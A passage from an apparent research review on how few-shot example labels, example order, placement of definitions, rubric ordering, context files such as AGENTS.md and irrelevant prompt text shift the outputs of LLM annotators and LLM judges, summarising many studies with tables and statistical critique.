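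Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. By these error counts, the 3:1 judge agreed with the human verdict on 63.5% of the NExT-QA answers, compared with 59% and 65.5% for the judges with balanced examples. But nearly all the 3:1 judge's errors favoured the system under test. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that, on the full NExT-QA test set, the 3:1 examples raised the system's apparent accuracy about 27 points above the average for the other example sets. They add that developers tend to pick good answers as their examples, so prompts with mostly "Yes" cases are probably common.

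They suggest that the effect went only one way because the judge already leans toward "Yes". Examples mostly labeled "Yes" would add to this lean and turn many doubtful rejections into acceptances, while examples mostly labeled "No" would first have to cancel it. They could not test this because they did not record the judge's probabilities. Their figures give it little support. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the human rate on NExT-QA, and on MSVD-QA it was below with one set and above with the other.

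Another possible explanation follows from the additive model, in which a push flips only the items near the border. The acceptance rate would move in only one direction if many of the rejected answers were near misses and most of the accepted ones were clear matches. This is plausible here because the judge's instructions also counted an indirect match as a "Yes", so answers only loosely related to the reference could be hard to judge.

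The study's main weakness is that only one set had mostly "Yes" cases, and that set also differed in its questions. It had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the system's accuracy varied by only about 9 points between types of question, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. But that figure compares the questions the system had to answer and doesn't measure how the questions in the examples influenced the judge. The four cases may also have taught the judge to accept looser matches, in which case the judge would have learned something about the task rather than been swayed by the mix of labels.

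Prompts with a single example give some further evidence. Acceptance was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example's answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and one of the "Yes" examples came from a set with the usual mix of questions. But there were only two examples of each kind, and the video model was also given them, so its answers could have changed too. The study makes a good case that examples can inflate a judge's scores, though the claim that they cannot deflate them rests on one set of four cases.

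### How much depends on which examples the researcher draws

Researchers often choose one set of examples and report a single result. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets at random. With one example in the prompt, the whole system's accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across the sets, compared with 55.1% without an example. The first set alone would have suggested a gain of 16 points from adding an example. The average gain was 6 points, and five draws are too few to show that it differs from zero.

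Labels account for only part of this 18-point spread. The video model also received the example, and Ahmad and colleagues think it copied the length of the example's answer. Copying the length would help on NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and hurt on MSVD-QA, where most are single words. Consistent with this, adding an example lowered average accuracy on MSVD-QA by about 3 points.

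Accuracy varied less with four examples. Excluding the 3:1 set, it varied by 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 points on MSVD-QA. The peculiarities of individual examples probably partly average out, but four sets are too few to show how rarely a set of examples gives poor results.

In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues also compared random draws of examples, mostly with older models. The newest model they tested on toxic comments was Ministral-8B, which was 83% accurate on average and 67% in the worst draw. When they instead chose the examples most similar to each comment, the average rose to 86% and the worst case to 83%. But the largest gap between gender groups in how often the model made a particular mistake grew from 22 points in the worst random draw to 56 points in the worst case with similar examples.

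Choosing similar examples can also produce the one-label prompts that Liu warns about. The comments most similar to an insult are likely to be insults, so the examples may all be labeled "hostile". This does no harm if the new comment is also hostile. But a friendly joke that uses the vocabulary of insults would get the same examples, and they would push the model toward labeling it "hostile".

### Labels that no example shows

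With many categories and few examples, some labels will have no example. A model that treated the labels it had seen as a complete list would never use the others. In one condition of Liu's four-way task, the examples included cats, birds and fish but no dogs. Pythia-1B labelled only 1% of the dogs correctly, compared with 44% for Llama-3.2-1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B. The missing label was at a serious disadvantage in all three models, but Llama and Qwen could still supply it.

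Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, found a milder effect when they used models to predict people's answers to an American travel survey. For a question on how people had travelled, a model chose option 2 for 82.4% of respondents when all the examples had that answer and for 57.8%, still a majority, when none did. The difference is about 1.2 in log-odds, enough to move an answer from 50% to 77%.

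When Zhao and colleagues chose examples at random, the share was 80.0%, close to the result when all the examples had option 2. This is probably because option 2 was common among the real respondents, so most of the random examples had it too. If so, the mix is fair evidence of the true base rate, and a researcher who balances the examples to avoid bias removes that evidence and has to give the model the base rate in another way.

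In multiple-choice tests, the answer letter carries no information about the subject, so a preference for one letter is easier to call a bias. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) used 200 computer-science questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, with five solved questions as examples. They reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "A", then did the same for "B", "C" and "D". Every example remained correct. Accuracy changed most in the smaller models but also changed in the larger ones, although none had more than 8 billion parameters.

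Defining every label in the prompt may keep a model from neglecting those that have no example. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, asked models to choose among six reasons why one scientific paper cites another. The prompt defined each reason and illustrated it with a sentence. They scored the models with macro-F1, an average that counts rare and common categories equally and is 1 for perfect labelling. The open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.585 with solved examples for three of the six reasons, 0.600 with examples for all six, and 0.617 with none.

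With only 92 citations to compare, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of leaving out three labels runs from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.06, so a moderate loss is still possible. But the result makes it unlikely that the model ignored half of the categories. In Liu's prompts, by contrast, only the examples showed what the labels were. It is reasonable to guess that definitions have a protective effect, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, and no direct comparison has confirmed it yet.

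### Chat models and larger models

Most people use models trained to follow instructions and send their prompts in a chat template, the set of markers that separates the messages in a conversation. Liu tested two such models. Without the template, they behaved much like base models, with accuracy 52 to 87 points lower after eight identical labels than after balanced ones. With the template, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels, which Liu cannot fully explain. A result from a base model is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the effect in a chat model, and possibly to its direction.

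The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because the experiments added examples without varying the mix of labels in a controlled way. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine from the facts given. The table shows accuracy with and without examples.

| Model | Undetermined items, no examples | Undetermined items, with examples | True or false items, no examples | True or false items, with examples |
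|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 18% | 37% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 32% | 63% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 54% | 40% | 54% |

Adding examples made Gemini 2.0 Flash answer "unknown" far less often, but its overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points. Ling and colleagues describe gains of this kind as a shift in bias more than an improvement in reasoning. That description fits Gemini well, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which improved on both kinds of item. Examples can therefore change how often a commercial model gives each answer, but these figures do not show that the answers moved toward the examples' labels.

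In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026) gave GPT-4o 153 students' conversations with an AI and asked it to predict each student's score on a questionnaire about learning preferences. On one scale, 114 students counted as "sensing" and 39 as "intuitive". Without examples, GPT-4o identified 11 of the 39 intuitive students. With 60 examples drawn from the same mostly "sensing" population, it identified none of them and labelled 151 of the 153 students "sensing".

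This looks like majority-label bias, but it could also be a sensible response to weak evidence if the conversations reveal little about a student's preferences. Calling every student "sensing" would be right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 70% of the time without examples and 73% with them. That strategy might be acceptable to a researcher who wants the most accurate guess for each student, but it wouldn't work for estimating the share of intuitive students or adapting teaching to them.

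Other results from the same study do not fit a simple pull toward the majority. On a scale where 64% of the students were "sequential" and the rest "global", examples reduced the number of global students that GPT-4o identified from 13 to 4 out of 55, but raised the number for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 6 to 12. On a third scale, where the two groups were nearly equal, GPT-4o favored "reflective" without examples and "active" with them. Zamanifard and colleagues did not vary the mix of labels in the examples, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of that mix from the effect of the conversations themselves.

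None of these experiments tested a frontier model released in 2026, and the controlled experiments on label mix used models with at most 8 billion parameters, where the size is known. Their results cannot simply be extrapolated to larger models. Sharma and colleagues found the largest changes in their smallest models, but in Liu's main task the gap between balanced and identical labels was widest in the largest model, Qwen3-8B. It was the only one of the six models that did the task well with balanced labels, so it had the most accuracy to lose.

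## Does it matter where examples and definitions are placed?

A researcher who has chosen four labeled comments as examples and written a definition of hostility still has to decide where to put them. The examples can come in any order, before or after the new comment. The definition can go in the system prompt, the user message or the output format. Moving the examples or the definition does not change their content, so any change in the labels caused by moving them is a framing effect.

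### The order of the examples

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four example film reviews, two positive and two negative, on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than chance. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy varied little across orders on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points when the model classified sentences as subjective or objective.

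No order of examples worked well for every model. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next smaller version. The pattern of labels didn't predict performance either, which is evidence against recency bias as the whole explanation. If models simply favored the last labels they saw, prompts ending in two identical labels should have done badly with every model.

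With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly all reviews the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without any labelled data. They had the model write new reviews and label them under each order, then kept the orders that spread the labels most evenly. Average accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 67% to 82%. The method suits film reviews because half of them were positive. In a collection where one comment in twenty is hostile, it would favour orders that lead the model to label too many comments "hostile".

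The order of examples can matter because these models process text from left to right. When a model computes the activations for a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones. It therefore processes the first example without the others, the second using the first, and so on. Swapping two examples changes the activations for both of them and for everything that follows. The new comment comes last, so the model can use all four examples to process it in either order, but their activations will differ, and the answer may change as a result.

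Newer models vary less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5. It put each of ten sets of examples into ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 items. The standard deviation averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. For GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation across orders was 0.9 points when it sorted news articles by location, but 6.1 points when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

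Many answers can switch between right and wrong even when the spread in accuracy is only 2 points. If a tenth of the 500 items switched at random, the gap between the two accuracies would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. However, Li and colleagues did not run the same order twice, so some of the spread for a model such as GPT-5-nano may be ordinary variation between runs.

A researcher with labelled data can search for a good order for the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33% on the encyclopedia task across 128 orders, but scored 64% with the order that did best on a separate set of labelled items. The gains didn't carry over to other data. The best order for one set of maths problems was no better than a random order on another set.

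### Before or after the question

Cobbina and Zhou kept five examples in the same order and placed them together at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user message. The examples came after the question only when they were at the end of the user message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks, with 200 items per task, and measured accuracy and the flip rate relative to placing the examples at the start of the user message. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

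| Model | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | User message, before question | User message, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50% | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen 7B | 71% | 70% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen 72B | 83% | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Llama 3 3B | 59% | 58% | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 77% | 81% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 45% | 46% | 29% |
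| Mistral 8x7B | 57% | 59% | 56% | 12% |
| Cohere 8B | 94% | 92% | 93% | 5% |
| Cohere 32B | 96% | 97% | 96% | 86% |

Average accuracy was about 69% when the examples were in any of the three positions before the question, whether in the system prompt or the user message, and 45% when they came after it. The drop was small in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but it did not shrink steadily with size. Qwen 7B lost more accuracy than Qwen 1.5B, and Mistral 8x7B lost more than Mistral 7B.

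Cohere 8B's 5% accuracy is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model cannot simply have stopped using the examples. It may have answered one of the example questions, which now came last, or replied in a form that the scoring did not recognise. At least 88% of its answers must have changed between the two positions in the user message, because accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate (the share of answers that change). This lower bound is safer to use than the flip rates that Cobbina and Zhou report, which are above zero even for the position that is supposed to be the baseline.

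They suggest two causes. The first is that models read from left to right, so if the examples follow the question, the model has to process the question without them, and only the last few tokens before the answer can combine the two. The second is that training data usually has examples in the same place. Results from the large models show that a model can overcome the obstacle of left-to-right reading.

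Results on the other tasks were mixed. When the models sorted news by topic, average accuracy was about 80% with the examples in any of the three earlier positions and 77% with them after the question. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 33% to 34% in every position. Guessing among three answers would do as well, so we can't learn anything about position from this test. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B scored 42 with the examples after the question and 6 to 12 with them elsewhere. But the score measured overlap in wording with the reference solution, so the position may have changed how the model wrote its answers more than how well it calculated. Putting examples before the question is a sensible default, but researchers should still test it.

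In *LLM Shots*, Halil, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters where the system prompt ends and the user message begins. They kept the instruction, examples and question in the same order and changed only where the system prompt ended. Across 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40% of their tests showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The differences were mostly small. With four examples, the best arrangement, which put everything except the question in the system prompt, scored only about 2% higher overall than the worst.

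Placement can cause a serious failure even when its average effect is small. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini answered "False" every time when the whole prompt, including the question, was in the system prompt. All the examples had the answer "True", so the model wasn't copying their labels.

### Definitions in the output format

Software that collects labels often has the model fill in a form instead of writing freely. The developer sends the form with the prompt, as a list of fields and their allowed values, and can attach a description to each field. A definition of hostility can therefore go in the label field's description, the system prompt or the user message.

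*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) put identical definitions in each of these places. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as whether the conclusion came before or after the reason. The labels were the nonsense words "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava", so a model had to use the definitions. Without the definitions, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows accuracy for models without extra reasoning. In the last column, the system prompt had the right definitions and the output format had the same definitions paired with the wrong labels.

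| Model | System prompt | User message | Output format | Two places in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 75% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 59% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% |

Placement mattered most for the two older OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 lost 23 points when the definitions moved from the system prompt to the user message and 11 points when they moved to the output format. With reasoning on, it scored 100% in all three places, as GPT-5.5 did with or without reasoning.

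The evidence comes from one small task with 48 messages. Lin ran every condition five times and the results hardly varied, but every run used the same messages. GPT-5.4's 11-point gap amounts to about five messages, so a different set could easily give a larger or smaller gap. When the models had to fill in several fields at once, Lin found no reliable effect of placement.

Some of the gap may also be due to format rather than placement, because the output format is written in JSON, a notation for structured data. When Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but rewrote them as JSON, GPT-5.4 scored 79%, almost the same as with the definitions in the output format. GPT-4.1 fell to 83%, about halfway between its scores for the two placements. Lin treats the effect of format as minor, but for GPT-5.4 it is large enough to account for the whole difference between the system prompt and the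 output format.

The models rank differently on the conflict test. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to placement, but wrong definitions in the output format did not lower its score. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly wherever the definitions were placed, but lost 27 points when the definitions in the two places conflicted, and reasoning hardly helped. This would make sense if GPT-5.5 uses the text in both places, since a wrong definition in either could then affect its answer. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only by moving the definitions would have found no difference, and might have concluded that the descriptions in the output format didn't need checking.

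Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have followed the output format almost entirely. When the definitions were only in the output format, it applied them correctly 54% of the time. If it had followed the swapped definitions equally well and spread its errors evenly over the other three labels, it would have chosen the right label by accident about 15% of the time. It actually chose the right label 7% of the time.

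The conflicting prompt has different content, so these drops are not framing effects in the strict sense. The prompt contains two sets of definitions, and nothing in them shows which set is right. A human coder whose codebook contradicted the coding form would also have to guess. The test measures which source a model prioritizes, and Lin counts the system prompt as correct by design.

The same conflict can easily arise in practice if a researcher revises the definition of hostility in the system prompt but forgets the copy in the output format. That copy would usually be only slightly out of date, whereas Lin swapped the definitions completely, so the effect would probably be smaller. It would also be harder to notice. Keeping a single copy of each definition avoids the problem.

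Lin also added a field to the form where the model had to write its reasoning before giving the label. With the definitions in the output format, this raised GPT-4.1 from 77% to 98%, GPT-5.4 from 80% to 100% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 54% to 78%. The reasoning field has to come before the label because the model writes from left to right and can use only the reasoning it has already written. These gains are larger than the losses from putting the definitions in the output format. But Lin did not test the extra field with the definitions in the system prompt, so it may make the task easier wherever the definitions are placed, rather than fix a weakness specific to the output format.

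### The order and numbering of a judge's rubric

An LLM judge often works from a rubric, a list that defines what each score means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gave five judges a rubric that ran from 1 to 5, then reversed the list, shuffled it, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores when the list was reversed, 19% to 28% when it was shuffled, and 16% to 23% when the numbers were replaced. Qwen3-8B changed up to 46% of its scores when the list was reversed.

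Most of these changes were small. On the benchmark where Qwen3-8B changed 46% of its scores, the scores that GPT-4o changed moved by 1.2 points on average. Agreement with human scores hardly fell on that benchmark, and Qwen3-8B's correlation with them rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, when the list was reversed.

Li and colleagues did not report how many scores change when a judge is given the same prompt twice, so their flip rates include an unknown share of chance changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by running the original rubric twice. They also tested a version that kept the rubric's descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. They converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6) and compared them with the original scores.

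On a benchmark of news summaries, reversing the numbers changed 18% of GPT-5.4's scores and 19% of Gemma-4-31B's. But GPT-5.4 also changed 14% of its scores when given an identical prompt again, while Gemma changed only 2%, so the reversal accounts for about 4 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 17 in Gemma. The effect on GPT-5.4 was at most about 4 percentage points on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, which used a ten-point scale, it was 16 percentage points, compared with 33 for Gemma.

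A rubric is also a list of options, and a judge may favour certain positions in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by arranging five-point rubrics in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of the two close to 20% of the time. Because the bias differs between judges, no single order can suit them all. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, but adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

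The order of the rubric can also change which response scores highest. Xu and colleagues had judges score four responses to each prompt, once with the usual order and once averaged over the ten orders. The top response differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. It differed on 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position. Some of these differences may come from broken ties, because whole-number scores from a single order often tie and averages over ten orders rarely do.

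When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. The average score for a criterion typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its best and worst positions in the list, and by up to 0.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Averaging over different orders improved the correlation with human scores in 6 of 12 comparisons. This could not happen if the order shifted every text's score by the same amount, because the ranking of texts on each criterion would stay the same. A fixed order therefore favours some texts over others, even though it makes the scores look consistent.

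## What does a separate context file change?

A researcher can keep the definition of hostility in a context file that software adds to each session, instead of pasting it into every prompt. Software developers already work this way with coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

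### How the file reaches the model

A model can use a file only once its text is in the prompt. Either a program inserts the text when the session starts, or the model requests the file with a tool and the program returns the contents. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes both methods for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the start of a session, Claude Code gathers the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and every folder above it, joins them, and sends them as a user message right after the system prompt. It adds a subfolder's CLAUDE.md file when the model reads a file in that subfolder.

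Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines AGENTS.md files in order, from the top folder down. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, files in lower folders override those from higher ones because their text comes later in the prompt. So the model has to settle any conflict itself. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules.

How a tool loads the file could also affect labels. By default, Codex stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 KiB, so a long codebook may reach the model incomplete. Claude Code inserts the full text but doesn't reread the file on every turn, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. If a researcher corrects the definition of hostility in the file halfway through a session, the model may keep applying the old one.

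Once loaded, a context file is text, but its position, role tag and apparent authority may differ from those of pasted text. The file comes before the request if a program loads it at the start, and after the request if the model opens it. The role tag marks text as a system prompt, user message or tool result. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that each family of models has its own markers for these roles, so an effect of the tag in one family may not appear in another. Authority depends partly on the source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking that its models should follow when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

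*Position is Power* (2025) compared putting demographic information in the system prompt with putting it in the user prompt. Six commercial models showed more bias in how they described demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. But moving text from one prompt to the other usually changes its position as well as its role tag.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separated the effects of tag and position by moving a paragraph of bad advice from the end of the system message to the top of the user message. This changed the paragraph's tag but not its position, and the error rate moved by only a few points. Changes of position had much larger effects, and attributing the advice to an authority or giving it a confident tone each raised errors by 10 to 27 points. The experiment covered one model and one benchmark, but it suggests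 that a file's position and wording may matter more than its tag.

### Instructions, background and irrelevant text

A context file for the hostility task might contain an instruction, such as "count sarcasm aimed at another commenter as hostile". It might also give relevant background, such as that the comments come from a forum where regulars tease one another. If the researcher keeps the file in the same folder as the forum's software, it might also list the commands for testing the website, which are irrelevant to the labels.

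A change would be a framing effect only if the list of commands caused it. Comparing results with and without a context file therefore cannot measure bias unless the researcher knows which kind of text caused the change.

Real context files often mix all three. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues collected averaged 641 words, and 8 of the 12 included an overview of the code. Anthropic recommends keeping a file under 200 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that nobody had validated such advice by varying one feature of a file at a time.

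### Coding agents with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether context files help agents solve programming tasks, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark drawn from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had supplied a context file. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted every task without a context file and with one written by its own model, and also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

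Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2% on the new tasks (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). None of these changes was statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files implies a standard error of about 1.9, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 6%. Developers' files did better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

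Model-written files raised the average cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. GPT-5.2 had the largest increase. With a model-written file, its cost per new task rose from $0.38 to $0.57.

The agents cost more partly because they followed the instructions. They ran more tests and searched and read more files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that gap is probably because a context file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But the agents also used such tools more with a context file than without one on the same tasks.

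The overviews of the code were less useful. Agents with a context file did not reach the relevant code in noticeably fewer steps than agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps looking for the file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared agents working without a context file, with the whole file in every prompt, and with the material in wiki pages that they could open when needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, which gave 288 usable results.

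| Agent | No file | File always in the prompt | Pages opened on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences in success was significant, but a small experiment can miss a real effect. Khatri therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether the 95% confidence interval for a difference lies within a chosen margin. The intervals lay within 10 percentage points of zero for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

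These bounds are weaker than they look. In Khatri's simulations, the design detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and it would have needed 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect an effect of 10 points. The intervals were narrow mainly because agents always passed or always failed most of the tasks, regardless of condition. Such tasks provide little evidence about how a file affects tasks that agents sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

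The wiki was also about 10 times as long as the context file in one project and about 18 times as long in another, so those comparisons vary both the method of delivery and the amount of material. In the third project, a compiler called opshin, the two contained the same text. It includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the text, 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could open the text as a wiki page. Average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either method. Comparing 2.44 with 1.67 isolates the method of delivery, which is rare, but with only four or five tasks the difference could be due to chance.

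In both studies, the files seem to have changed what the agents did without clearly changing how often they succeeded. The same can happen in annotation, as in the earlier example of 100 comments.

Coding success is also a poor measure of biased judgement. An agent can run its code, see an error and fix it, so it may recover from a misleading line in the file. A model that labels a comment "hostile" usually gets no such feedback. The result on following instructions is more relevant to annotation than the result on coding success, because an agent that follows a file's instruction to switch tools may also follow a file's rule about sarcasm.

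### Irrelevant text and individual answers

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with meaningless text comes close to testing an irrelevant context file. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in an extra user message between the system prompt and the question, which is where Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md.

Instability here is the average absolute change in a model's chance of answering a question correctly, so gains and losses add up instead of cancelling. The table shows results for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last two columns exclude the change expected from random sampling.

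| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions fell by 12 points. Grok 4.20 had the same change in average accuracy as GPT-5.5, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell almost twice as much. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered more questions correctly with nonsense text in its context, and the reason is unclear.

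Even 10 tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer text generally had larger effects, but it also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 had a correlation of only 0.08. A trial run with a short file may therefore not show which questions a long file will affect.

Real web pages and earlier questions and answers also made the models unstable. On MMLU-Pro, the questions affected by different kinds of text partly overlapped within a model, with an average correlation of 0.37. Between models, the average correlation was 0.00, so a researcher cannot expect a list of fragile comments made with one model to apply to another.

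Adding more text to a prompt does not always have a stronger effect on the answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated a statement of a different answer up to 1,000 times in prompts for six open models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Some answers flipped at once, some only after many repetitions, and some not at all. Hu and colleagues prove that the effect of repetition levels off in an idealised model with unlimited room for text. If each repetition instead added the same amount to the log-odds, enough repetitions would flip any answer.

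Reasoning before answering makes models more stable. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step on MMLU-Pro, instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but raising the level from medium to high did not further shrink the drop on its worst-affected questions.

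With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that irrelevant text had caused, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Labelling a comment requires applying a rule but no arithmetic, so reasoning may help less with annotation than it did on these benchmarks.

### A sentence about another person

Unlike made-up words, ordinary text is often connected to the possible answers. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the preceding sentence contains a possible answer. Models had to choose "she" or "he" to fill the blank in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". The blank refers to the customer, whose gender the sentence does not reveal.

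Some prompts began with another sentence, in which the technician told the customer that "she" (or "he") had finished the repair. That pronoun refers to the technician, so it reveals nothing about the customer. As a control, Kumar and colleagues used unrelated sentences without pronouns, such as "The sky is blue." They tested five open models of 8 to 22 billion parameters on 360 sentences and presented the two options in both orders.

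The models were more likely to choose a second pronoun of the same gender as the first, and "she" had a stronger effect than "he". The control sentences changed the answers less in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. In most models, the gender of the first pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else Kumar and colleagues measured, including the order of the options and the stereotype attached to the role.

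The study measured stereotypes using people's ratings of how feminine each role seemed. Without a preceding sentence, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles with higher ratings. After a sentence containing a pronoun, this relationship remained significant only for Llama when the pronoun was "he", and it was weaker. A researcher could therefore find gender stereotyping in Phi-4 using isolated sentences but not find it after adding one sentence before them.

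That would not prove the stereotype was gone. Suppose the log-odds of "she" are −0.5 for one role and +0.5 for another, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 62%. Adding 4 to both log-odds would raise the probabilities to 97% and 99%. The log-odds would still differ by 1, but the difference would be hard to detect with a few hundred answers per sentence.

Some of the effect may also come from the models misunderstanding the sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked them separately which of the two people the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen2.5 7B to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, where guessing would give 50%. If a model takes the blank to refer to the technician, repeating the technician's pronoun is reasonable. Kumar and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so we don't know whether human answers would shift too.

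They then tested whether copying the first pronoun, or a general bias toward one gender, could explain the results. They took 180 pairs of sentences about the same two people and put each pair in both orders. Their test, which extends the QQ equality from research on question order, compares how often the two pronouns have the same gender in each order. It counts a pair as "contextual" only if the difference between the two orders is larger than the combined change in how often each pronoun is female.

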